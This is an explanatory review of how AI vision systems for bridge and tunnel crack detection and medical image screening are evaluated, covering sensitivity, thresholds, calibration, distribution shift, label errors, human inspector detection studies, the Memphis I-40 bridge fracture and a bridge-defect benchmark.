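# AI vision for inspecting structures and diagnosing disease: reliability, failure modes and certification

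## What inspection models do and how their errors are counted

Automated visual inspection uses computer programs to find damage or disease in images. In civil engineering, the images are photographs of bridges, tunnels and buildings, and the programs look for cracks, rust and crumbling concrete. In medicine, the images are X-rays, including mammograms (breast X-rays), and photographs of the retina, and the programs look for signs of disease such as tumours or small bleeds. Most current systems in both fields are neural networks, which are programs containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that developers set by training the network on example images.

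Structural inspection and medical diagnosis developed separately but face a similar difficulty. A missed crack or tumour can lead to deaths, yet most of the structures and people examined have nothing seriously wrong with them. A useful system has to find rare defects or disease without overwhelming inspectors and doctors with false calls, meaning flags where there is no defect or disease. It also has to work on images from cameras and scanners that its developers may never have tried.

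### Three tasks

Classification labels a whole image, for example as "cracked" or "not cracked". Detection draws a box around each finding. Segmentation marks the individual pixels that belong to a defect or lesion. Sjölander, Belloni and colleagues (2025) explain in *TACK Tunnel Data (TTD)* that classification establishes only whether damage is present, while segmentation lets an engineer measure a crack's length, width and area. Some segmentation models also separate one crack from the next. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, a paper presenting a large collection of bridge photographs, Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues (2026) consider this separation critical for tracking damage over time.

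Medical systems divide up in the same way. Outlining the liver in a CT scan, an example from *Metrics reloaded* (2022), is segmentation. A single product can combine tasks. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes a mammography program, Transpara, that does both detection and classification. It detects suspicious regions, scores each from 1 to 100, and marks those above a set level, 60 by default. It then classifies the whole examination with a score from 1 to 10, based on the most suspicious region.

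### How a network learns from labelled images

Sjölander and colleagues drove a vehicle with seven infrared cameras through three tunnels at about 5 km/h. The resulting dataset has 3,774 images, 785 of which contain cracks. One annotator outlined the damage, a second checked the outlines, and a senior expert settled disagreements. They then trained a segmentation network on the labeled images. In this kind of training, a program compares the network's output for a batch of images with the labels and computes a single number for the error, called the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Developers keep some images out of training so they can test the network on new examples.

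This is hard with cracks because they are thin. In the tunnel images they cover less than 0.5% of the pixels, so a network that marked nothing would still classify more than 99% of pixels correctly. To counter this, Sjölander and colleagues based half of their loss on overlap with the labelled cracks and selected equal numbers of cracked and uncracked images. The second step has a drawback, described below.

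In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues combined retinal photographs from India, France and the United States. Each photograph had a grade from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The researchers trained a network to distinguish grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4, which mean that the patient should see a specialist. Training reinforces the use of any cue that predicts the label, including shortcuts, which are cues other than the disease or defect itself.

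### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Testers score a model against a reference standard, the finding that they take as true, such as a biopsy result. Each item then falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a real defect or disease that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A true negative (TN) is a sound item that the model leaves alone, and a false positive (FP) is a false call. Three ratios follow:

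- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real defects or diseases that the model flags. Computer scientists call it recall.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of sound structures or healthy patients that the model correctly leaves unflagged.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are real. Doctors call it positive predictive value.

All three depend on what counts as one item. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from the British screening programme. The system flagged a quarter of the cases in which cancer was found between two screening rounds. It marked the correct breast in 88% of these flagged cases, but the actual lesion in only 58%. All of the flagged cases count as successes if the item is the patient,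 although a doctor who followed the mark would sometimes have examined the wrong spot.

Performance measures vary by task. Steel inspectors plot sensitivity against flaw size in a probability-of-detection curve, and researchers usually judge segmentation by how much the pixels marked by the model overlap with the labelled ones.

### Thresholds, ROC curves and calibration

Most models produce a score, and someone must choose the operating threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more real findings but also produces more false calls. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme. The program scores mammograms from 0 to 100. At a threshold of 23, sensitivity was 84% and specificity was 82%. They chose 23 because it gave the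 highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a rule known as the Youden index.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to that rule because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they say is almost never the case in medicine. They want the threshold to depend on how much harm a missed disease and a false call each do. Suppose a patient has disease with probability *p*, treating a sick patient brings benefit *B*, and treating a healthy one does harm *H*. Treatment is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, so the threshold *t* should satisfy *t* / (1 − *t*) = *H* / *B*.

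Their example is a model that estimates the chance of cancer in women awaiting surgery for an ovarian tumour. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, equivalent to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary operations per necessary one. Further testing would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how bad each error is. Sjölander and colleagues reasoned similarly when they labelled their tunnels. They mostly kept doubtful cracks, because an inspector can look at a false call and dismiss it but has nothing to prompt a check for a crack the model missed.

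To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy items flagged (1 − specificity) at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ovarian model reached 0.91.

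The area depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave the area unchanged, yet at any sensible threshold even a woman at very high risk would be advised against extensive surgery. The division would destroy calibration, the match between scores and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients it gives a 20% chance of cancer have cancer. The cost calculation above works only with calibrated scores, which many products do not supply. Kelly and colleagues found that the Google system's scores did not match disease probabilities perfectly, and suggested adding a separate model to correct them.

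### Why rare findings make most flags false

Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of inspected items that have the defect or disease. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% classifies 10,000 images.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a real finding | 1,000 | 50 |
| Real findings flagged | 900 | 45 |
| False calls | 450 | about 498 |
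| Share of flags that are real | 67% (two in three) | 8% (one in twelve) |

Both columns use the same model. A flag multiplies the odds of a real finding by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. At 10% prevalence, this raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:1. At 0.5% prevalence, it raises them from 1:199 to only about 1:11.

Screening programmes work near the right-hand column. In the Swiss data, 130 of the 22,673 examinations, just under 0.6%, were of women with a known cancer. At the threshold of 23, the program flagged about 4,200 examinations and 109 of the cancers, so roughly one flag in 39 was correct. The radiologists, reading in pairs and discussing doubtful cases, recalled 706 women and found 115 cancers, about one for every six women recalled. The comparison is somewhat biased in the radiologists' favour, because most of the known cancers are known only because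 the radiologists recalled the woman.

Many test collections have a high prevalence of defects, which puts them far to the left of the table. Sjölander and colleagues balanced both their training and test images so that half contain cracks. At that prevalence, the model in the table would have a precision of 95%. Farronato and colleagues left out photographs without defects. These choices make training and labelling affordable, but precision measured on such collections will usually be far higher than an inspector would get on a routine survey of sound concrete.

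### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the images developers used to train or test a model and the images it processes in use. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard division of these shifts into types. Here, *X* stands for the image and *Y* for the true label.

**Changed image appearance** (covariate shift) means that the distribution of *X* changes while the correct label for any given image stays the same. Tunnel linings, for example, differ in texture. One of the three tunnels that Sjölander and colleagues photographed has smooth pre-cast concrete, while another has concrete sprayed onto blasted rock, whose uneven surface casts shadows that make cracks hard to see. Cameras differ too. The five crack collections in *CrackSegFlow* (2026) include photographs from handheld phones and scans made under laser light,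 and the paper describes performance across collections as the main bottleneck in crack segmentation. In a neighbouring field, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks to classify aerial photographs of landscapes in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. The networks labelled about 98% of images correctly on the original collection and between 84% and 93% on two others with matching categories.

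In the Swiss mammograms, the program caught 90% of the cancers imaged on Siemens machines and 66% of those imaged on Philips machines, using the same threshold of 23. Cancers found at screening had a median score of 75 on Siemens machines and 28 on Philips machines. Only 35 of the cancers were imaged on Philips machines, so the exact gap is uncertain, but scores were also much lower across all Philips examinations, including those without cancer.

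A change in the appearance of images shifts a model's scores, which alters its calibration and, at a fixed threshold, its sensitivity, specificity and precision. The area under the ROC curve may or may not fall. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system at two London services with a threshold set on images about eight years older. It flagged 11% and 12% of women, compared with 4% and 5% for the first human reader, although the area under the curve was still 0.98. They attributed the difference partly to newer mammography machines and partly to changes in the mix of patients and in the readers' habits. In such a case, a new threshold can correct much of the problem. It helped less on the Swiss Philips machines, where the best threshold for that device raised sensitivity only to 77%.

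**Changed prevalence** (prior shift) means that the share of real findings changes, while defective and sound items each look as they did before. Cracks appear in 36% of the images from one of the Swedish team's tunnels and in 14% of those from another. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table above, precision would be 91% in the first tunnel and 75% in the second. In medicine, Fernández-Narro and colleagues mention seasonal illness, and a chest X-ray model for pneumonia would be exposed to this shift every winter. A change in prevalence alone affects precision and calibration but not sensitivity, specificity or the ROC area. In practice, prevalence seldom changes alone, since a population with more disease may also have more advanced disease, which is easier to see.

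In **concept shift**, the meaning of the label changes, so the same image would receive a different label. Two of the five collections in *CrackSegFlow* mark a crack as a line one pixel wide along its centre, while others mark its full width. A network that correctly outlines the full width will score badly against the centre lines. For chest X-rays, Roschewitz and colleagues used one collection in which radiologists had re-examined the images for pneumonia-like shadows, and another whose pneumonia labels came from written radiology reports. A model trained on one and tested on the other is scored against a different definition of pneumonia from the one it learned. Concept shift can change every measure, including the ROC area, even if the model and the images stay the same.

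The right remedy depends on which kind of change has occurred. Adjusting a model's output for a new prevalence is easy, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same adjustment can badly damage calibration if the real cause is a new scanner. They also found that, in samples of 250 mammography examinations, a statistical test on the model's scores detected only 25% of scanner changes, while tests on image features extracted by a trained network detected at least 80%. To separate the causes, their method estimates the new prevalence, adjusts the old data to match it, and checks whether the old and new data still differ. It uses no labels from the new site, so it cannot detect a change in what a label means.

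### The reference standard is uncertain too

All the figures so far depend on the test labels being correct, and crack labels usually record only what people could see in a photograph. Xu, Zou and Okatani (2023), in *How Do Label Errors Affect Thin Crack Detection by DNNs*, note that annotators often miss thin cracks when an image is blurred, badly lit or taken from too far away. They deliberately corrupted the labels in 10% to 50% of their training patches and tested the resulting networks against careful labels. Missing labels did more harm than extra ones, which supports the Swedish team's habit of keeping doubtful cracks.

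Test labels also contain errors. Farronato and colleagues hired a firm to outline defects, checked a tenth of the images in each batch, and sent the batch back if more than 10% of the outlines were wrong or more than 10% of the defects were missing. This is a serious effort by the standards of the field, yet they still describe the labelling as subjective even among experts. An accepted batch can still have several per cent of its outlines wrong or its defects missing, so nobody can use such labels to show that a model misses only one crack in a hundred. A crack too fine for the camera will be absent from both the labels and the model's output, so the test will not count it as a miss. Measuring the structure itself up close would catch it but cost much more.

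A biopsy can confirm disease, but doctors take one only when something already looks suspicious, so researchers have to wait to learn whether everyone else was healthy. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and counted any cancer that appeared in that time, including those found at the next screening round. The Google system's sensitivity was 54% for all these cancers and 91% for those that the original screening had found. Some of the later cancers may have been invisible or not yet present on the first mammogram, so the 54% figure probably counts cases that no reader could have caught. The 91% figure leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed.

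Outlines are even less certain. According to the literature review in *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026), people who label medical images can agree that an object is present but differ substantially about where its edge is.

### A sign and its consequence

Finding a crack does not establish that a structure is weak. Sjölander and colleagues say that a crack does not always compromise a tunnel's safety directly. It matters because it often starts or speeds up other damage, such as corrosion of the steel fibres in the concrete. How much load the structure can still carry depends on things a surface photograph may not show, including the internal reinforcement and the forces acting on the cracked part. Engineers work this out with a calculation or a computer model of the structure, for which the crack's size and position are only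 inputs.

In medicine, too, detecting an abnormality does not settle what to do about it. Kelly and colleagues separated invasive and high-grade cancers from lower-grade ones still confined to where they began, because the first group is more likely to kill. If two systems had equal sensitivity but one mainly found cancers in the second group, that system could help patients much less. Roschewitz and colleagues used retinal classes that divide patients by whether they need a referral, so the labels already include part of the judgement about what to do.

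Medical models have a better chance than structural ones of learning about consequences, because a hospital can link an old image to what later happened to the patient. In *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure*, a review of monitoring by vibration sensors, Zhang and Liang (2025) observe that structures rarely fail in a measurable or repeatable way and that most of the available data come from healthy ones. Photographs have the same limitation, because a developer can collect thousands of pictures of cracked bridges but very few of bridges that later fell down.

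## How well human inspectors find cracks in steel bridges

The obvious standard for an automated crack detector is how many cracks human inspectors find. Researchers have measured this for steel bridges in the United States, where a main concern is fatigue cracks, which grow as traffic repeatedly loads and unloads the metal. In a routine inspection, inspectors assess the bridge's general condition, often from the ground. In a hands-on inspection, they get within arm's reach of the steel, usually from a lift.

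### The Purdue test

For *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019), Campbell, Snyder and colleagues built a mock bridge at Purdue University in Indiana. They hung short pieces of girder about 25 feet above the ground, added a wooden deck for shade and put braces in the inspectors' way. The main test used 147 painted specimens containing 70 cracks, from ½ inch to 5⅜ inches long. The researchers grew 51 cracks by loading the steel repeatedly and cut the other 19 at rivet holes with an electrically charged wire. Thirty inspectors from state and federal agencies and private firms examined the specimens from a lift, in the same order and with the same instructions. They took just over four hours on average.

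The average inspector found 46 of the 70 cracks, a sensitivity of 65%. The best found 60 (86%) and the worst 22 (31%). Inspectors also made an average of 90 false calls each, ranging from 14 to 268, so only about one call in three was correct. The false calls include marks that inspectors noted only as possible cracks needing a further test, so the count somewhat overstates their errors.

Some inspectors were better than others at telling cracks from harmless marks. Campbell and colleagues found that inspectors who made more false calls did not tend to find more cracks. If the inspectors had differed only in how readily they called something a crack, both numbers would have risen together, as they do when a model's operating threshold is lowered.

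Inspectors found longer cracks more often, detecting 46% of those between ½ inch and 1 inch and 91% of those over 5 inches. The figure for short cracks probably overstates how well inspectors find them in general, because most of the shortest ones were at rivet holes, where the detection rate was about 16 percentage points higher than for other types of crack of the same length. All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, one of them 3¼ inches long.

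The researchers stopped two other parts of the test after 11 inspectors because the results were so poor. Inspectors on the ground found 4% of the cracks, although the girders completely hid some of them. On weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust, inspectors found 11% even at arm's length. The test was partly responsible for this low rate, because rust gradually covered the cracks, whereas the movement of the steel on a real bridge would keep them fresh.

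Campbell's doctoral dissertation, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, reports that inspectors' personal traits and working conditions together explained only a small part of the variation in their performance. All of the inspectors could read the smallest print on the eye test. In the statistical model, an extra hour of inspection raised the chance of finding a crack by about 4 percentage points, and ten more years of experience lowered it by about 2. One possible reason experience did not help is that most inspectors had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers. An agency therefore cannot identify its good inspectors from their records, and Campbell recommends a practical test instead.

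### From hits and misses to a detection curve

The 65% figure depends on the mix of cracks in the test. With more long cracks, the same inspectors would have scored higher. Engineers get around this by fitting a probability-of-detection (POD) curve to the hits and misses. A common model assumes that the logarithm of the odds of a hit rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the crack's length:

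ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α + β ln *a*

Here *a* is the crack length and *p* is the probability of detection. A program fits α and β by maximum likelihood, which means it chooses the values that make the observed hits and misses most probable. Engineers can then solve the equation for the length that corresponds to a given probability. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the crack length that inspectors detect half the time is *a*₅₀ = e^(−α/β). At *p* = 0.9 the odds are 9 to 1, so the left side is ln 9 and *a*₉₀ = e^((ln 9 − α)/β).

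Suppose an inspector examines 80 cracks, 20 of each length:

| Crack length | Found | Missed | Odds of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 5 | 15 | 1 to 3 |
| 1 inch | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 inches | 15 | 5 | 3 to 1 |
| 4 inches | 18 | 2 | 9 to 1 |

The odds triple each time the length doubles, so the model fits exactly, with α = 0 and β = ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.58. The inspector's *a*₅₀ is 1 inch and *a*₉₀ is 4 inches.

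These are only estimates, and with 20 cracks of each length, luck could have changed them considerably. To allow for this, engineers calculate the standard error *s* of the log-odds at each length:

*s*² = var(α) + 2 ln *a* · cov(α, β) + (ln *a*)² · var(β)

The fitting program gives the variances and covariance. Subtracting 1.645*s* from the log-odds gives a lower bound with 95% confidence. At 4 inches, *s* is 0.54 and the lower bound on the detection rate is 79%, compared with the estimated 90%. The bound reaches 90% only at about 9.8 inches, a length engineers write as *a*₉₀/₉₅. This is more than twice the length of the longest crack in the test, so it depends on extending the curve beyond the data. With ten times as many cracks and the same proportions of hits, *a*₉₀/₉₅ would fall to about 4.9 inches.

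For the Purdue inspectors as a group, *a*₅₀ was 1 inch and *a*₉₀ was 5½ inches, slightly longer than any crack in the test. Campbell and colleagues could not put a 95% bound on *a*₉₀ because the inspectors varied too much. The simple calculation above treats every result as an independent trial, but the 2,100 Purdue results came from 30 people of very different ability looking at the same 70 cracks, so they contain much less information than that many independent trials would.

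Three of the inspectors were no more likely to find long cracks than short ones. Leaving them out reduces *a*₉₀ from 5½ inches to 4½. But a bridge owner can't identify such inspectors without testing them, so the 5½-inch figure better describes what the owner gets.

### Condition ratings and drone images

The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) had already found that inspectors disagree. It was the first comprehensive study of the reliability of visual inspection since national inspection standards began in 1971. In the study, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven test bridges. In the routine inspections, they rated the condition of each main part of a bridge from 0 to 9. Their ratings of the same part covered up to five different values. The researchers predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within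 one point of the average and 95% within two. These differences matter because the federal government uses the ratings to help decide which bridges qualify for repair money.

The researchers concluded that even in closer, in-depth inspections, inspectors using only their eyes were unlikely to find the kinds of defects that agencies order these inspections to detect.

Campbell tested drone inspection on the Purdue specimens, with four inspections in which people used a drone on site and 19 in which they studied images at a desk. Performance again varied widely, even though an inspector at a desk can study an image for as long as necessary, and she concluded that human factors have a substantial influence whatever the method. Four field inspections are too few to show whether drones help on average. The figures for hands-on inspection may not apply to people who review photographs, so a developer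 comparing a model with those people needs to measure their performance too.

Campbell also found variation in the steps after detection. Five inspectors recorded the remaining thickness of a badly corroded steel member in different ways, and four engineers interpreted the inspection reports and the design code differently when they calculated how much load the member could carry.

### The fractured girder at Memphis

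The Purdue inspectors knew they were taking a test and looked closely at every specimen, but an inspector on a real bridge may not look closely at all. The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis, Tennessee. Each of its two main spans is an arch, and steel girders tie the ends of the arch together to keep them from pushing outwards, as a string holds a bow. On May 11, 2021, a contractor inspecting the bridge's cables noticed that one of these tie girders had broken more than halfway through. A complete break could have brought down the span. The authorities closed the bridge that day and did not fully reopen it until August 2.

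*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) traced the fracture to weld repairs the fabricator made before the bridge opened in about 1973. Hydrogen in the weld metal had caused two cracks, 6¾ and 8 inches long, on the inside of the hollow girder. In 1982 a contractor tested the weld with ultrasound, which can reveal flaws beneath the surface, but found a minor defect and missed both cracks.

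In 2011 the Federal Highway Administration advised states to check similar welds with ultrasound unless they had already done so. Arkansas, which was responsible for inspecting the bridge, did not have to repeat the check because of the 1982 test, which had missed the flaw, according to UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022).

The fracture then grew in three sudden stages. The first stayed inside the girder. The second broke through to the outer face, and Santosuosso and colleagues think this crack appears in a kayaker's photograph from 2016 and in drone video from May 2019. The second stage left only the top 6½ inches of a side plate about 32 inches deep intact, so the visible crack was probably around two feet long. The third stage, after the 2019 video, cut through the rest of that plate and the top of the girder. *Data Analyses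 from Seismic Instrumentation Installed on the I-40 Bridge*, an analysis that began after the closure, detects the crack in data from the bridge's vibration sensors as early as 2018.

Arkansas inspected the bridge every year in this period, and its rules required inspectors to get within arm's length of the tie girders. The same man was responsible for inspecting the damaged section in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* reports that he thought it was unsafe to move the inspection platform along the outside of the girder. His supervisor replied that this was standard practice, and the state dismissed him.

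The state's review also blamed his managers for not acting adequately on colleagues' complaints about his work, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The managers nominally rotated the lead inspector, but they let the same man examine the same spans each time. In 2018 they sent someone else, who had never inspected that part of the bridge, and he missed the crack too. Inspection reports did not make clear who had examined which part. A separate federal review made 18 recommendations but found that the programme complied with the rules.

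The drone video failed for a different reason. According to the Arkansas Department of Transportation's *ARDOT Confirms Failure in Inspection Process and Vows to Increase Redundancies* (2021), a contractor recorded it while inspecting the cables and upper part of the bridge. The girder was visible but was not part of that job. The state's own inspector examined the bridge four months later and reported no problem with the girder.

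A crack of about two feet is more than four times the length that the Purdue inspectors found 90% of the time. A POD curve gives the chance of finding a crack when someone examines the right place in the right way, and for years no one did that at Memphis. Software that scanned every frame of the 2019 video might have flagged the girder, but it would have helped only if the contractor had run it on parts of the bridge outside the assignment and someone had been responsible for following up.

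### What "as good as a human" can mean

A developer could compare a model with the average Purdue inspector, who found 65% of the cracks, or with the best or the worst. A model that found 40% would outperform only the worst. The inspection conditions matter even more than the choice of inspector. A model that found 30% of cracks would do much better than people inspecting from the ground, who found 4%, but slightly worse than the weakest hands-on inspector. A fair comparison must use the same cracks and the same access to the structure, and count false calls as well as hits.

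Equal detection rates can still have different consequences. All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, which would be practically impossible if each had independently had a 35% chance of missing any given crack, so some cracks are hard for everyone. A model that missed the same cracks as people would add little, but one that found them could be valuable alongside an inspector even if its overall detection rate were lower. A model that consistently missed certain cracks would also put every bridge where an agency used it at risk, whereas a weak inspector affects only the bridges on one round.

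Current human performance may also be too low a standard. Campbell and colleagues suggested several pass marks for a practical test of inspectors, but thought the data varied too much to choose one. The simplest required inspectors to find 70% of the cracks, and the average inspector in their study would have failed. Another option was to set different marks for different types of crack, because a 1-inch crack across a critical weld can be more dangerous than a 3-inch crack in a bridge with many beams to share the load.

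## Detecting damage in photographs of concrete bridges

Water and salt get into a concrete bridge through its cracks and can rust the steel bars inside. The rust expands and pushes pieces of concrete off the surface (spalling), which can expose the bars. Much of this damage is visible in photographs. A complete automated system has to photograph the whole bridge in enough detail, find the damage, measure it and record where it is.

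### Photographing the bridge

Inspectors can take the photographs by hand or with a drone. Farronato and colleagues flew drones in a zigzag, with the camera pointing straight at the concrete, to cover large surfaces. For fine detail, they had the drone hover while its camera zoomed in and took a grid of close-ups, which software can join into one picture.

Flying under a bridge is harder because the deck blocks satellite positioning. Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen, in *Evaluation of a UAS-based Bridge Inspection Framework* (2025), flew a drone under a 130-metre concrete bridge near Ghent, Belgium. It made seven passes under the deck, about 5 metres from the structure, and took 1,282 photographs in 19 minutes. It strayed from the planned route by half a metre on average and by more than 2 metres at worst, so they recommend staying at least 2 metres from the bridge. At the ends of the bridge,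 where traffic ruled out close flying, they walked the route with a handheld camera.

How small a crack the photographs can show depends on the ground sampling distance (GSD), which is the width of concrete that one pixel covers:

GSD = *p* × *d* / *f*

Here *p* is the pixel spacing on the camera's sensor, *d* is the distance to the concrete and *f* is the focal length of the lens. Doubling the distance doubles the GSD, and doubling the focal length halves it.

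Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Inspect Any Crack*, tested how fine the GSD must be to measure a crack's width. They used a phone to photograph a 1.5 mm wide crack from eleven distances. From 30 cm or closer, their program measured the width to within about 1%. From 40 cm it gave 2.0 mm, and from 120 cm about 6 mm. They recommend a GSD of 0.08 mm or finer.

That is very demanding for a drone. At 5 metres, the wide-angle lens on the Ghent drone has a GSD of roughly 1.4 mm, so a crack 0.3 mm wide would fill about a fifth of a pixel. To reach a GSD of 0.08 mm with the same lens, the drone would have to fly about 30 cm from the concrete. A telephoto lens could do this from further away, but each picture would then cover only about 42 by 32 cm. The underside of the Ghent bridge is about 130 by 20 metres, so covering it once would take nearly 20,000 pictures, even with no overlap. Finding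 a crack usually takes less detail than measuring it, so an agency could photograph the whole bridge coarsely and then take close-ups of suspicious places, though the coarse pass would still miss the finest cracks.

### Finding and measuring damage

Inspection photographs are too large for most networks. The photographs Farronato and colleagues collected average 16.7 megapixels, and processing just one at full size exhausted the memory of a powerful graphics processor. The usual solution is tiling, or cutting each photograph into smaller squares and running the network on each one. Farronato's team used squares 1,024 pixels wide and started a new one every 768 pixels, so that a crack at the edge of one square also appears in the next. When they shrank whole photographs instead, every trained model they compared lost at least half of its score.

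Detecting a crack is enough to send someone to look, but measuring it requires segmentation, which marks the crack's pixels to form a mask. The program that Rostami and colleagues built first fills small gaps in the mask and deletes specks. It then thins the crack to a line one pixel wide along its centre. At each point on this line, the distance to the nearest pixel outside the crack is half the crack's width. The program doubles that distance and multiplies it by the GSD to get the crack's width in millimetres.

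American guidance classifies cracks narrower than 0.2 mm as hairline, those up to 0.5 mm as fine, those up to 1 mm as medium and anything wider as wide. In phone photographs taken from 20 cm, the program's width estimates differed from caliper measurements by an average of 7.3% across 41 points. This is accurate enough to classify most cracks correctly, although the program estimated one 0.80 mm point at 1.01 mm, which would move it from medium to wide. No point was narrower than 0.5 mm, so the program's accuracy on hairline and fine cracks is unknown.

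### Placing findings on the structure

The bridge's owner also needs to know where each finding is, and the same damage can appear in many overlapping photographs. At Ghent, Bartczak and colleagues built a 3D model of the bridge with software that matches features between photographs. Processing took 28.6 hours, and the model differed from a laser scan by 3.2 cm on average.

The detector drew 16,822 boxes on the photographs from under the deck. For each box, a program traced lines from the camera's position through the box until they hit the 3D model. It discarded about 6,000 boxes that missed the model or landed on the road, the ground or fittings such as streetlights. It then merged boxes that fell within 30 cm of each other, which left 1,813 places for a person to check.

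### Why thin cracks score badly

To judge a mask, researchers usually calculate its intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels that both the model and the label mark as damage, divided by the number that at least one of them marks:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a straight crack is three pixels wide, and the model marks it at the right width but one pixel to the side. In each row of pixels across the crack, the model's mark and the label overlap on two pixels and together cover four, so the IoU is 0.5. The same error would give an IoU of 0 for a crack one pixel wide and 0.98 for a patch of spalling 100 pixels wide. An inspector would accept all three marks as correct.

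When a model has to outline each defect separately, researchers usually report mean average precision (mAP), which they calculate in four steps:

1. Sort the model's marks for one type of defect from most to least confident.
2. Count a mark as correct if its IoU with a labelled defect is at least 0.5 and no earlier mark has already matched that defect.
3. Work down the list, calculating precision and recall after each mark, and plot one against the other. The area under this curve is the average precision.
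4. Repeat with stricter IoU limits of 0.55, 0.60 and so on up to 0.95. Average the ten results, and then average across the types of defect.

A model can get a low score without missing any cracks. Suppose a model finds every crack three pixels wide and makes no false calls, but marks each crack one pixel to the side. All of its marks pass at the limit of 0.5 and fail at the other nine, so its average precision for cracks is 10%.

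### The Cracks in the Foundation benchmark

Farronato and colleagues released Cracks in the Foundation in May 2026. The dataset has 12,896 photographs, mainly of European bridges, with outlines of 103,827 defects in six classes. They trained 17 models on part of it and tested them on the rest. They also tested models that had not been trained on it, including SAM 3, which outlines whatever a user names or points to, and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The table gives average precision in per cent. The two columns for trained models show the best result for each class of defect, which did not always come from the same model.

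| Defect | Trained models, boxes | Trained models, masks | SAM 3 given the defect's name, masks | SAM 3 given the true box, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algae | 59.3 | 49.6 | 1.0 | 56.0 |
| Crack | 38.3 | 8.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Network of cracks | 31.8 | 24.1 | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| Crack with mineral deposits | 20.5 | 10.3 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| Rust | 36.8 | 32.6 | 8.8 | 46.0 |
| Spalling | 30.5 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
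| Best model's average (mAP) | 36.2 | 24.2 | 2.0 | 34.2 |

The trained models were much better at putting a box around a crack than at marking its pixels. For the last column, the researchers gave SAM 3 the true box around each crack, so it did not have to find the crack, and its masks still scored only 1.9%. Much of the low crack score therefore comes from poor outlining. That is a serious weakness if an engineer wants to measure the crack, but a lesser one if the aim is to send someone to look at it.

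Outlining does not fully explain the low scores, because the score for boxes is also low, at 38%. The way the test counts cracks may be part of the problem. If the label shows one long crack and the model reports it in three pieces, at most one piece can match. mAP therefore cannot be converted into the share of cracks found or compared with the 65% that the Purdue inspectors found in steel. That comparison would require a count of cracks found and missed at a stated rate of false calls.

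People find this task difficult too. Early in the project, several non-experts labelled the same photographs and mostly disagreed about whether a defect was present. Where they did agree, their outlines had an average IoU of 0.68, which would pass only four of the ten limits. The researchers later rejected 8 of the 15 batches they received from the labelling firm, and the worst was missing 42% of its defects. After corrections, they estimate that about 3% of the outlines are false and 4% of the defects are missing. Errors this rare could not explain most of the models' low scores. However, the reviewers corrected existing outlines rather than drawing their own, so it is unclear how well a second expert would score on the thin cracks.

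The benchmark also leaves out photographs without defects, so it cannot measure how often a model wrongly reports damage in sound concrete. The same bridge can appear in both the training and test sets, although the same spot never does. Different parts of a bridge often have the same concrete and weathering and are photographed with the same camera, so a model may do worse on bridges outside the training set.

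The untrained models scored near zero, with the largest version of Qwen3-VL reaching 2.4% for boxes, but the researchers used simple, standard prompts. In a 2026 report for Michigan's transportation department, *Enhance Bridge Image Attribution Through Automated Post Image Processing*, Attanayake, Battu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro described bridge photographs well but could not place boxes accurately. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

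A little training can also make a large difference. Rostami and colleagues tested SAM 2, an earlier model in the same family as SAM 3, on a collection of road crack images, where its F1 score was at most 13%. F1 is another measure of overlap, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and is never lower than IoU. After they trained the model on about 22,000 crack images from other collections, adjusting less than 0.1% of its weights, its F1 score rose to 68%.

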